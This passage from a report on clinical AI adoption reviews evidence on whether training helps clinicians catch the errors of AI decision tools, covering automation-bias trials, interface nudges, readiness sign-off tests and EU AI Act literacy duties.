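Participants had evidently noticed that something was wrong with the AI, but they did not know which of its answers to doubt. In the MIT model, people can't learn when to overrule the tool from an example that lacks the correct answer. Using the tool without guidance after go-live may have a similar effect if staff rarely find out whether they or the tool was right. The figures are rough, partly because 43% of participants viewed the X-rays on a phone.

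Ramezanzade, Dascalu and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Training Dental Students to Use an Artificial Intelligence–Based Platform*, randomised 18 students in Copenhagen to an hour-long individual training session or a five-minute training video. The students then judged 292 teeth with deep decay, predicting whether removing the decay would expose the pulp, the soft tissue inside the tooth. An AI model also made a prediction for each tooth and was right on 78% of them.

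The session covered how such models work, how accurate this one was and what its limits were. It also included 11 practice cases, but these taught students to judge the depth of decay, not to recognize where the model made mistakes. Trained students agreed with the model on 83% of teeth and the others on 76%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 69% and 68%.

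More agreement with a tool is only useful if it comes when the tool is right. The published averages are enough to check this, because each tooth had only two possible answers. Let *a* be the percentage of all teeth on which students agreed with the model and it was right, and *b* the percentage on which they agreed and it was wrong. The model was wrong on 22% of teeth, and students who disagreed with it on those were right, so:

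agreement = *a* + *b*

accuracy = *a* + (22 − *b*)

For the trained students, *a* is 65 and *b* is 18. For the others, *a* is 61 and *b* is 15. Dividing by the 78% of teeth on which the model was right and the 22% on which it was wrong gives:

| Share of the model's predictions that students agreed with | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| When the model was right | 83% | 78% |
| When the model was wrong | 82% | 68% |

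On these figures, the trained students agreed with the model almost as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Ramezanzade and colleagues suggest that the training increased trust without causing automation bias, but by this calculation it may have caused that bias. With nine students in each group, the difference could be due to chance. The result is still a reason not to judge a training session by how much more often staff agree with the tool afterwards.

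### From online workers to clinical staff

Unlike most of these participants, clinicians know their subject. This should help them, because they can often recognise the kind of case in which a tool fails and make a better decision without it. At least when the tool does a job they already do well, they are more like the people looking for traffic lights than the people answering exam questions. A primary care assistant who photographs eyes for an AI test can't read a retina, so training on the tool's errors has to teach the assistant to refer the patient when the tool is likely to be wrong.

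Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even experts, however. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives figures for the experiment in which mammogram readers saw suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced readers from 79.7% to 19.8%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which may have taught the readers to trust the system, but everyone saw them, so the experiment can't show how much they contributed to the later errors.

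Errors are also much rarer in practice. The AI was wrong on more than half of the questions in the 2021 experiment, about a quarter of the cases in Cabrera and colleagues' tasks, and 22% of the teeth. At Johns Hopkins, Transpara gave a low rating to a mammogram with cancer in 17 of 24,427 examinations. A radiologist who read 50 mammograms a day would see such an error about every six weeks. People who know the next error is only a few cases away have good reason to stay alert, and according to the prescribing paper, automation bias increases as automation becomes more accurate.

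Finally, staff have to remember what they learned. The online experiments tested people in the same sitting as the lesson, and the Berlin students worked with the aid on the day they trained with it. A nurse who trains in January may go until summer before seeing a patient the tool has missed. The experiments do not show how much of the benefit would remain by then, but a department can find out by testing staff several months after the session on a few new cases with the same failure patterns.

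## Whether trained clinicians catch a tool's mistakes

Most AI decision tools leave the final decision to a clinician, who has to notice when the tool is wrong. A common argument for pre-use training is that it makes this check dependable. The argument has five premises:

1. The clinician has information that can expose the error.
2. The tool's errors are of kinds that people can recognise.
3. Training teaches clinicians to recognise them.
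4. Clinicians remember what they learned when they are under pressure.
5. Stepping in does more good than harm.

Small weaknesses in the first four compound. Suppose the clinician has the necessary information for 80% of the tool's errors, 80% of those are of a recognisable kind, training covers 80% of the recognisable ones, and the clinician remembers the lesson 80% of the time. The clinician then catches only 41% of the errors.

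### Two trials with trained doctors in Pakistan

Two randomised trials in Pakistan come closest to testing the whole argument. All the doctors in both trials had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to judge a language model's output critically.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports the earlier trial, which ran from December 2024 to May 2025. After the course, researchers randomised 60 doctors to use conventional resources with or without GPT-4o. The doctors had 75 minutes for up to six written cases. Graders scored their possible diagnoses, the evidence they gave for and against each one, and their proposed next steps.

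Among the 58 doctors who finished, those with the model averaged 71.4% and those without it averaged 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points, and the two groups took about the same time per case. But the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so they must have rejected some of its good suggestions or never asked for them.

The trial has since appeared in *Nature Health*, according to LUMS, the Lahore university of its lead researcher, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi. Doctors outperformed the model in 31% of cases. Qazi said these cases involved "red flags, contextual factors" that the model seemed to have missed. On average, however, departing from the model hurt the doctors' performance more than it helped.

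*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the later trial, which tested what happens when the advice is wrong. In the summer of 2025, researchers randomised 44 doctors into two groups, who could choose whether to use ChatGPT's advice on six cases. One group was offered its real recommendations, while the other was offered recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases.

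| | Sound advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Right diagnosis ranked first | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If the planted errors affected only the other three cases, the adjusted fall in reasoning scores on those three was about 28 points. On the same assumption, the unadjusted figures imply that doctors still ranked the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases with errors. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of these doctors may never have seen the wrong advice.

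Neither trial had an untrained group, so neither measured what the course added. The earlier trial measured how much access to a model helped trained doctors, and the later one measured how much the model's errors worsened their performance. The 14-point fall could have occurred whether the course had halved the harm from those errors or had no effect.

Descriptions of the trials sometimes misstate what the comparison groups received. *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), the abstract of a talk at KAUST, a Saudi university, credits the 27.5-point gain to the course, although both groups had taken it. The abstract also calls the comparison group in the later trial "unassisted," although those doctors could consult sound AI advice.

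Comparing the results with those of untrained doctors elsewhere doesn't solve the problem. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 American trial in which 50 doctors who had not taken such a course scored a median of 76% with a language model and 74% without it. The gain in Pakistan was much larger, but doctors there scored only 43% without the model, so they had far more room to improve.

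A better trial would randomise doctors to take the course immediately or later, then give everyone sound advice on some cases and wrong advice on others. If the course works, the trained doctors will reject more of the wrong advice without rejecting more of the sound advice.

### Information that could expose the error

Clinicians are most likely to catch an error when they have information the tool lacks, such as a relative's worry about a patient whose deterioration score is low. Trials with written cases remove this advantage, because the doctor and the model are given the same text. These trials may therefore underestimate how many errors clinicians would catch at the bedside.

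However, clinicians and tools can make the same mistakes independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, all based on difficult cases. An AI assistant listened and suggested diagnoses, but the researchers randomly hid its suggestions in some consultations.

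With the suggestions visible, the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations, up from 62.3%. When the assistant was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestion agreed with it 55.8% of the time, while doctors who could not see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 38.8% of the time. That difference could be due to chance. But the 38.8% figure still weakens the argument that doctors will catch a tool's mistakes, because in nearly two out of five of the assistant's errors, the doctor's own judgement would have seemed to confirm the mistake.

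A doctor who suspects an error may still not know the right answer. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested 228 physicians on complicated sepsis cases, a type the researchers' AI model handled poorly. Without AI advice, the physicians chose the best treatment 47.1% of the time. Training them to recognise such cases would not by itself have improved those choices.

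Clinicians can also have the evidence they need and fail to use it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 doctors decided whether to give a drug to each of 60 fictitious patients and immediately saw each result. An AI system had supposedly classified the patients as either highly or less sensitive to the drug, but the labels were meaningless because, in both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

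They gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. They later rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the highly sensitive patients and 51 for the rest, although the correct rating for both was 50. Following the labels had produced misleading evidence, since a doctor treating at those rates would see about 19 recoveries among the 30 highly sensitive patients and 14 among the other 30, only because more of the first group got the drug.

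In a second experiment, the drug had no effect and the doctors did not realise it. Training might have helped, because nobody had told them to question the labels or shown them how. A trainer could teach them to compare treated and untreated patients who have the same label. The result is still a good reason not to expect staff to discover a tool's errors through experience alone.

### Errors that a course can teach

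Image tools often have failure patterns that a trainer can show, such as false alarms caused by nipple shadows. A language model's errors can be hard to spot even when they are easy to describe. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a test in which Omar and colleagues put one false detail, such as an invented laboratory value, into each of 300 written cases. Six language models elaborated on the false detail in 66% of their answers on average, and in 44% when their instructions included a warning against this.

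A doctor can quickly learn that models base advice on false facts in the notes. But this advice reads well and agrees with the notes, so it doesn't look wrong. The review argues that even doctors who have learned to look for such errors may miss them. It does not measure how often this happens. Doctors could still catch the errors by checking the facts behind the advice instead of watching for odd wording.

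The evidence that courses teach doctors to recognise errors is weaker than it first appears. In *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence* (Qunaibi, Al-Qaaneh and colleagues, 2026), 326 general practitioners and internists from 39 countries took similar multiple-choice tests of clinical decisions before and after watching a 1.5-hour online course on using AI. The average score rose from 56.9% to 77.6%, and the share who passed rose from 6.4% to 58.6%.

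The doctors could use GPT-4 only in the second test, and there was no control group. The improvement therefore combines the effects of the course, the model and having taken a similar test before. Qunaibi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the course from that of the AI, but consider it unlikely that the AI alone explains the gain. Their results don't rule that out, because a model that answers such questions well could raise scores considerably without any course.

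The study also did not measure whether doctors rejected the model's wrong answers. In the course, they were told to examine the model's output carefully, and they did take slightly longer on the second test. But the share who believed that AI was right more than 80% of the time nearly tripled. That belief may have been accurate for these questions, but it could lead to over-reliance if the doctors applied it to tasks on which the model does worse.

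Experiments with example cases offer more encouraging evidence that people can learn to predict a tool's errors, but doing so did not always improve their decisions.

### Remembering the lesson under pressure

Studies show little about how well clinicians remember their training in a busy clinic. The Pakistani doctors had an average of 12.5 minutes for each of six cases, with no patients waiting and no interruptions. Nurses who get a deterioration alert while giving another patient medicine have much less time to recall their training.

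Pressure probably matters most when an answer is hard to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify. A radiologist can look at a marked spot in seconds, but confirming a drug interaction may mean leaving the patient's record and searching another source.

Some evidence suggests that doctors keep thinking for themselves when they use AI tools in real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot used before patients' consultations with specialists. If the doctors had been copying the chatbot's assessments, their notes should have differed from those of doctors who worked without it. The researchers trained a classifier to tell the two sets of notes apart, and it did little better than chance.

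This is evidence that the doctors didn't copy the chatbot wholesale, but they could have ignored it for bad reasons as well as good ones. The trial doesn't show how they would have responded to a persuasive but wrong answer.

A department can make the lesson easier to remember by tying it to a specific moment. "Check the date of the kidney test before accepting a dose" is easier to apply than "be critical of AI," and the software can show the test date next to the dose.

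### When stepping in does good

A clinician who overrules a tool may correct an error or spoil a right answer. Let *p* be the share of cases the tool gets right, *h* the share of its wrong answers that the clinician gets right, and *f* the share of its right answers that the clinician gets wrong. If all mistakes are equally serious, the clinician improves on the tool only when:

*h* × (1 − *p*) > *f* × *p*

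*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) provides the counts needed to check this. In 2023, the researchers had 223 German dermatologists rate 24 images of skin lesions on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant, first alone and then with AI advice. They made the AI wrong on five images and told the dermatologists that it was about 80% accurate, but gave them no other training on it.

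| Final answer | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 2,986 | 490 |
| Wrong | 1,251 | 625 |

The dermatologists gave the right answer in 490 of the 1,115 cases where the AI was wrong, so *h* was 44%. They gave a wrong answer in 1,251 of the 4,237 cases where it was right, so *f* was 30%. Overall, their final answers were right in 65% of cases, about one percentage point more than when they worked alone. The AI alone was right in 79%.

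The dermatologists were nevertheless good at resisting bad advice. When they started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 86% of the time. But when they started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer only 10% of the time. A hospital that tested only whether they resisted the AI's errors would have concluded that they were an excellent check on the tool.

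The scoring probably makes the dermatologists look more stubborn than they were. An answer near the middle of the scale counted as wrong, so a dermatologist who moved from "probably benign" to "unsure" after seeing correct advice got no credit, even though that doubt might lead to a biopsy in practice.

By contrast, the physicians whom Chanda and colleagues tested with a language model adopted correct advice in 64% of the cases where they had initially been wrong, and resisted wrong advice in 65% of the cases where they had initially been right. When a citation seemed to support the model, they were more likely to adopt correct advice (77%, against 34% without support) but worse at resisting wrong advice.

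Training that only makes clinicians more trusting or more sceptical will improve either how often they accept the tool's correct advice or how often they reject its wrong advice, and worsen the other. To be a better check on the tool, they have to get better at telling right advice from wrong, so a department should measure both rates before and after a session.

Clinicians can do better than the dermatologists did. Readers in the NHS breast screening study removed most of the AI's false alarms, although they also overruled 93 correct recalls. Clinicians can also ask for another test or opinion instead of replacing the tool's answer. This overturns fewer correct answers, but it takes time and can expose patients to unnecessary procedures. Removing a harmless mole is a less serious mistake than leaving a melanoma, so it can be worth overruling several correct answers to catch one dangerous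 error.

### Is the interface more important than teaching?

Some researchers think doctors often fail to benefit from AI because of how they have to work with it. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues customised GPT-4 to give its own assessment of a case, compare it with the doctor's and comment on where the two disagreed. They randomised 70 American doctors to see the AI's assessment either before or after making their own.

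| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| AI after the doctor's own assessment | 82% |
| AI before the doctor's own assessment | 85% |

Scores did not differ significantly overall between doctors who saw the AI's assessment first and those who saw it second, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw it first scored 8.9 points higher. This seems to contradict the common advice to form an opinion before looking at the tool's. However, the AI alone scored 87% to 90%, depending on the measure, so its influence usually helped. The researchers did not plant any errors, and seeing a wrong assessment first might have done more harm than seeing it second.

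Doctors who went first also influenced the AI. In a sample of their cases, the AI's supposedly independent assessment included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI went first, only 3% of its assessments included all three diagnoses that a doctor had given for the same case. Lopez and colleagues found the same kind of influence in their simulations.

Seeing the AI's assessment second raised the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. Everett and colleagues credit the overall gains to the customised design, because an ordinary version of the model brought no significant improvement in the 2024 American trial, which used the same cases. But the doctors in that trial also had less experience with AI. About 32% had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the new trial.

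*Hospitalists Are Already Using AI* (Maw, Pandita and Burden, 2026) cites the Everett trial as evidence for combining "targeted training" with a well-designed workflow. But the training was very limited. According to Everett and colleagues' 2025 preprint, a facilitator briefly showed the doctors how to paste a case into the AI and reminded them that its output could contain errors. The trial is therefore better evidence that a good workflow can help doctors with little training than that training makes the workflow effective.

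*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that the format of a model's advice had a large effect on physicians' accuracy in radiology. Neither a standard answer nor a list of possible diagnoses significantly improved accuracy compared with no advice.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* provides the most direct evidence that an interface can help doctors resist errors. Researchers gave 72 doctors with AI training recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, again with errors planted in three. To test whether a warning could direct the doctors' attention, the researchers also showed one group the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, supplied by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher, although the true effect could be anywhere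 from about 1 to 14 points.

This was a randomised trial of two interfaces, and no study here compares trained and untrained doctors as rigorously. Current evidence therefore supports changing the interface more strongly than adding another general course. But all 72 doctors had some training, so the trial can't show whether the traffic light would work without it. Users have to know what an amber light means and what to check when they see one.

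Penda's alerts had little effect before it added coaching, which supports the view that the interface and teaching depend on each other. Korom and colleagues also found that clinicians with the tool gradually made fewer of the mistakes that triggered a red alert, apparently because the alerts were teaching them. A few clinicians continued to leave many alerts unresolved and may have been disengaged.

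Clinicians learn from alerts like these how to avoid their own mistakes, but not how to recognise the tool's. Those who learn from the tool every day may even become less likely to question it. They therefore also need training on the tool's known errors.

### When tools outperform their users

A more accurate tool gives clinicians fewer errors to catch and more right answers to spoil. Suppose clinicians correct 60% of a tool's errors and wrongly overturn 4% of its right answers. For every 1,000 cases, their effect would be:

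| Tool's accuracy | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 120 | 32 | 88 more right |
| 90% | 60 | 36 | 24 more right |
| 95% | 30 | 38 | 8 fewer right |
| 99% | 6 | 40 | 34 fewer right |

The clinicians are equally skilled in every row. As the tool gets better, they have to overrule it more selectively to keep improving on it.

*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of earlier studies and found that clinicians working with a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone. In the 2026 Penda trial, the more common mistake was failing to act on sound advice.

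*Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard, whose team studied 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78% of them on one measure of accuracy, but the radiologists did not improve on average with its help because they gave its output too little weight. Rajpurkar proposed letting the AI read the cases on which it is confident and giving the rest to clinicians, who would see its advice only when they were unsure.

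This would stop clinicians from overriding the AI's correct answers when it is confident, but they could also no longer catch its confident mistakes. It would therefore be safe only if the AI's confidence reliably indicated whether its answer was right. Training would also change, because clinicians would mostly see difficult cases and would often have to decide them without the tool.

A tool that is better on average can still be worse at particular tasks. HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (2026) reports that leading models were very accurate at naming a final diagnosis but worse at listing the possibilities a doctor should consider. Newer models may have narrowed this gap. But even a model that reasons perfectly cannot take account of a symptom nobody entered or a change only the nurse has seen.

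The case for having clinicians check the tool is therefore strongest when they have information that it lacks. When both have the same information and the tool interprets it more accurately, training should put more emphasis on accepting good advice. A second opinion from the tool may then be a better check on the clinician than the clinician is on the tool, provided that the clinician's opinion doesn't influence the tool's output. In simulations by Lopez and colleagues, poor clinician input lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 10.4 points when the model answered without reasoning, but by only 1.7 to 4.4 points at its higher reasoning settings.

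Clinicians also need to keep the skills they use to check a tool's output. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites a study in which endoscopists who routinely used AI became worse at detecting abnormalities without it. A department that relies on its staff to catch a tool's mistakes should therefore have them work through some cases without the tool, both before and after go-live.

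## Who must be trained, by whom, and when they are ready

Staff are ready for a tool when they can do their own part of the work with it, including when its output is wrong or missing. Counts of how many people attended the training, feel confident or use the tool don't show that anyone is ready, though they are easier to collect.

Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, has published unusually full figures on training attendance and software use. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* (Merlino, Blue and colleagues, 2026) describes how the group introduced software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinician's note. The software does not advise on patients, so the figures are mainly evidence about the logistics of training thousands of people.

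| Group | Eligible | Attended training | Used the tool at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot users of this product | 108 | 104 | 104 |
| Pilot users of rival products | 188 | 186 | 165 |
| Main group, especially primary care | 4,525 | 4,193 | 3,574 |
| Further specialties | 664 | 644 | 532 |
| Complex specialties | 645 | 621 | 451 |
| Total | 6,130 | 5,748 | 4,826 |

Attendance was 94%, partly because nobody could have the tool without the training. But 922 people attended and never used the tool. The share who never used it was highest in the complex specialties, for which the maker was still improving the software. A specialist who decided to wait for a better version may have understood the tool better than a colleague who signed every draft without reading it.

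Merlino and colleagues report no test of competence, so their figures can't show how many clinicians would notice a wrong dose in a drafted note. The clinic's "established users" had the tool draft notes for 70% of eligible visits, but that group included only people who had used it at least 50 times, so the figure leaves out anyone who gave up early.

Clinicians' confidence is no better as a measure of readiness. Korom and colleagues report that at Penda's Nairobi clinics, every clinician with AI Consult who answered a survey believed it had improved their care, and 75% called the improvement substantial. But about a fifth of these clinicians' visits ended with a red warning unresolved.

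### Four jobs around one sepsis tool

The standard for readiness depends on the job. The table below uses the second Epic sepsis model as an example. The division of work and the checks are invented.

| Job | What this person must be able to do | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare assistant who measures vital signs | Enter readings promptly with the time of measurement, and tell a nurse about alarming ones at once | Watch the assistant take and enter an abnormal set |
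| Nurse who receives the alert | Reassess a flagged patient, and know that a new arrival without a blood count has no reliable score | Present one flagged patient who is well and one unflagged patient who is ill |
| Doctor who decides on treatment | Look for signs of infection apart from the score, and treat suspected sepsis without waiting for a flag | Give written cases, some with misleading scores |
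| Clinical lead | Explain the threshold and the local test results, and get the alert switched off if it misbehaves | Rehearse an outage and a faulty update |

The assistant doesn't need to know how many flags are right, and learning it would take time away from patients. But on a short-staffed night, one nurse may take the readings, receive the alert and call the doctor. That nurse needs to pass the checks in the first two rows. Hospitals should therefore assign training by what people do on a shift rather than by job title.

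The clinical lead's job is the hardest to fill. People whom Nair and colleagues interviewed at a Swedish cardiology unit said that leaders of AI projects should have a background in both clinical work and IT. Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* calls for a designated person with technology expertise, ideally in AI, to lead the use of AI tools across an organisation. The Joint Commission accredits American hospitals, and CHAI, the Coalition for Health AI, includes health systems and technology companies. If a small hospital has nobody with both backgrounds, a senior nurse or doctor could share the role with someone from IT, as long as staff know which of them can stop the tool.

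Overall attendance can also hide a gap on one shift. Suppose a ward trains 36 of its 40 nurses, or 90%. If the four who missed it all work permanent nights in a team of eight, half of the night nurses who might receive an alert are untrained. The overall figure can also hide untrained agency nurses and doctors on short contracts. A ward should therefore set its go-live condition by shift. For example, it could require that at least two people on every shift have passed the sign-off and can take over an alert from someone who hasn't.

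### The maker, the hospital or both

Ambience Healthcare, the tool's maker, did most of the teaching at Cleveland Clinic. It ran live online group sessions three times a day and staffed a round-the-clock chat line, where it answered more than 900 questions in an average of two minutes each. This support, which few hospitals could provide alone, helped the clinic train and enrol over 4,000 clinicians in just under 16 weeks.

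The contract set milestones for the number of clinicians enrolled in each wave, to align the maker's incentives with the clinic's. Such a contract rewards the maker for getting clinicians trained and using the product, but gives it no reason to spend time teaching them when to reject a draft, and some reason to avoid the subject. Cleveland Clinic partly guarded against this by having one of its own senior informatics doctors or an experienced physician user at every session. They were also needed because clinicians often asked about the clinic's own policies on the tool. The paper describes a success, but several of its authors work for Ambience and have a stake in that success.

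The Swedish radiology department relied more on its own staff. In interviews for *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice*, one technologist said that a purchase usually includes some hours of support, in which someone from the company shows staff how to use the system and points out pitfalls. After that, staff taught each other. One radiologist, a "super user," answered colleagues' questions and passed their requests for changes to the company. Another doctor gave lectures. Less experienced radiologists asked specialists for help with problems.

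This kind of teaching is available when someone needs it and uses the department's own cases. It also depends on who is on duty, and it can pass on misplaced trust. One radiologist read images in parallel with the tool and came to trust it when their readings matched. That is a sensible habit, but matching readings can both be wrong. The study's 12 volunteers, from a department of 40, probably liked AI more than their colleagues did, and the study did not measure what anyone had learned.

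Hospital teachers aren't neutral either. A technologist recalled that the doctor who lectured on the Swedish tool had also "promoted the AI system to his colleagues." Managers who have paid for a licence want people to use the tool, and a doctor who argued for buying it may struggle to teach its faults.

| Taught by | Main strengths | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| The maker | Knows the design, the excluded patients and coming updates; can teach thousands quickly | Doesn't know local procedures; gains from wide use |
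| Hospital staff | Know the patients, the equipment and whom to call; stay after go-live | May not know how the maker built and tested the tool; enthusiasts may oversell it; teaching takes them from patients |
| Both | Each can cover what the other doesn't know | Each may assume that the other has covered the errors |

Joint teaching is the best choice for most hospitals if they divide the work explicitly. The maker can explain the product, and the hospital can teach its own test results, how the tool tends to fail locally and how to respond to a flag. The hospital should also run the sign-off. It could agree to pay the maker for each person who passes instead of each person who attends, but the maker would then benefit from an easy test and so should not write or mark it.

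Clinicians also need teachers during the first days of live use. Dash, Macalalad and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Emergency Medicine*, recommend that emergency doctors who know the tool be on site at first to coach colleagues and solve problems. They also recommend short tip sheets and a daily debriefing, so that each shift hears about problems found on the one before.

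### What Penda's coaching added

Penda's experience suggests that training after go-live can matter as much as training before it. Clinicians who had only up-front training left a red warning unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits.

Penda's "active deployment" included the coaching and peer comparisons described earlier. Clinical leaders also held teaching sessions on real visits in which a clinician had acted on a red warning and improved the patient's care, and they publicly recognised clinicians who used the tool well. The share of visits with an unresolved warning fell to 20%, while it stayed at 40% in the silent group.

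Clinicians' errors also changed. The table shows how many fewer errors reviewers found among clinicians with the tool than among those without it:

| Type of error | First month | After active deployment began |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 16.7% fewer | 31.8% fewer |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% fewer | 10.3% fewer |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% fewer | 16.0% fewer |
| Treatment | 4.3% fewer | 12.7% fewer |

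Korom and colleagues take the larger effects in the second period as evidence for active deployment, but this evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals shows that the improvements in diagnosis and treatment between the two periods could each be due to chance, and the effect on choosing tests became slightly smaller. The faster tool and the extra practice could also explain part of the change. Every clinician with the tool was in a clinic that got the coaching, so nobody can tell how they would have done without it. Penda could have found out by starting the coaching a month later at half of its clinics.

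A hospital that copies the scheme should change what it rewards. Clinicians improve their ranking by clearing red warnings, whether they correct a mistake or follow bad advice. A few red warnings in Penda's later trial gave unsafe or inappropriate advice. Teaching sessions should therefore include examples of patient visits in which a clinician rightly refused the advice, and the hospital should review a sample of unresolved warnings before counting them against anyone.

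### What a sign-off could test

A sign-off is a check that someone can do their part of the work before they use the tool on patients. Researchers seldom focus on this kind of check. Morales-Cevallos, Ma Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Use of artificial intelligence in education and training of radiology*, reviewed 29 studies and found only eight that focused mainly on applied or objective performance, such as interpreting images. The review includes studies that used AI to teach radiology as well as those that taught radiologists about AI, so fewer than eight are relevant here. About 86% of the studies reported good results, but many of these results were for outcomes such as learners' confidence.

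A badly designed test can pass people who never question the tool. If it has ten cases, the tool is right on eight and the pass mark is eight, a nurse who agrees with every output will pass. The hospital should score the cases where the tool is right separately from those where it is wrong. Suppose there are ten of each, all new to the learner, and a pass requires eight correct decisions in both groups:

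| Learner | Handles correctly when tool is right | Handles correctly when tool is wrong | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good at both | 90% | 90% | 86% |
| Follows the tool too readily | 90% | 60% | 16% |
| Rejects the tool too readily | 60% | 90% | 16% |
| Always follows the tool | 100% | 0% | 0% |

About one good learner in seven fails by bad luck, so everyone should get a second attempt on fresh cases. That raises the good learner's chance of passing to 98%, but also raises the chance for each of the next two learners to 29%. A longer test would separate them better but take more time. The pass mark is a judgement about how much harm a mistake could do, and a hospital could reasonably set a higher one for a doctor who may withhold treatment than for a nurse whose next step is to re-examine the patient.

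Some mistakes should fail a clinician regardless of their total score. A nurse who decides 19 out of 20 cases correctly, but would wait for the tool to flag an obviously ill patient before calling for help, is not ready. The test should also include a few practical tasks, such as silencing a repeated alert, finding the time of the newest blood result and reporting a fault.

Even a good test on cases will miss problems that only arise in live work. The Penda clinicians who wrote their notes too late to use the advice could still have passed a written test. Sign-off therefore also needs a colleague to watch the clinician use the tool with a few patients in the first weeks after go-live.

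Hospitals that are short of staff don't have to send a nurse home for failing a test on the software. The nurse can go on caring for patients while a colleague on the same shift takes the alerts, and a radiologist who fails can read without the tool's marks until there is time for more practice. If a large share of a department fails, the problem is probably the training or the display, and the clinical lead should postpone go-live.

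### When to train again

A sign-off applies to one version of a tool at one threshold. Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to set up clear channels with toolmakers so that the people monitoring a tool hear about updates that may require an extra performance check. Whoever runs the training should hear about these updates too, because the results of that check determine what staff have to relearn.

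| What has changed | What staff need |
|---|---|
| The maker releases a new version | The new local test results, and practice on any new failure pattern |
| The department moves the threshold | A short notice with the new share of flags that are right and any change in the response |
| Someone joins or moves to another ward | Full training and sign-off before first use, or only the local differences if they know the tool |
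| Someone returns after a long absence | The sign-off again, with training only if they fail |
| Nothing, but months have passed | A few fresh cases, including some the tool gets wrong |

A new threshold can greatly reduce the share of flags that are correct, even if the change seems too minor to mention. Flagging intermediate mammograms would have had this effect at Johns Hopkins. A radiologist who had not heard about such a change would soon conclude that the software had broken.

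New staff arrive all year, so a hospital needs training they can take alone. Cleveland Clinic put self-study modules in its staff learning system for people who could not attend live sessions, and added more only after establishing that self-study could train people adequately. Other hospitals should also check that self-study works before expanding it. They can do this by giving the same sign-off to people who learned alone and people who attended a session.

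Nobody knows how fast clinicians forget a tool's failure patterns, but a department can run a small experiment to set its own interval for refreshers. If it trains 60 nurses, it can retest 20 of them after three months, a different 20 after six and the last 20 after a year. Each nurse is retested only once because taking the test refreshes memory. If most of the first two groups pass and the third does badly, a refresher every six months is a reasonable choice.

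### Binding rules and advice in December 2026

The European Union has the most explicit law on this subject. Article 4 of its AI Act has applied since February 2025 to providers, which make AI systems, and deployers, which include hospitals that use them. It originally required them to ensure that their staff were AI literate. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, now requires them only to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy." According to its preamble, a stricter duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller ones.

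The measures must still take account of people's experience and training, the setting, and the people on whom the system is used. They must also cover others who operate the system on the organisation's behalf, which would include agency staff. But the text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adds that no organisation has to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual." A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls this an obligation of means rather than a purely voluntary one. A hospital could comply by running suitable courses without ever testing anyone, but it would break the law if it did nothing.

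Stricter duties will apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include AI medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale.

| Provision | Whom it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Makers | Supply the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it |
| Article 26 | Hospitals | Give oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need; monitor the system; suspend it and report if it may present a risk |

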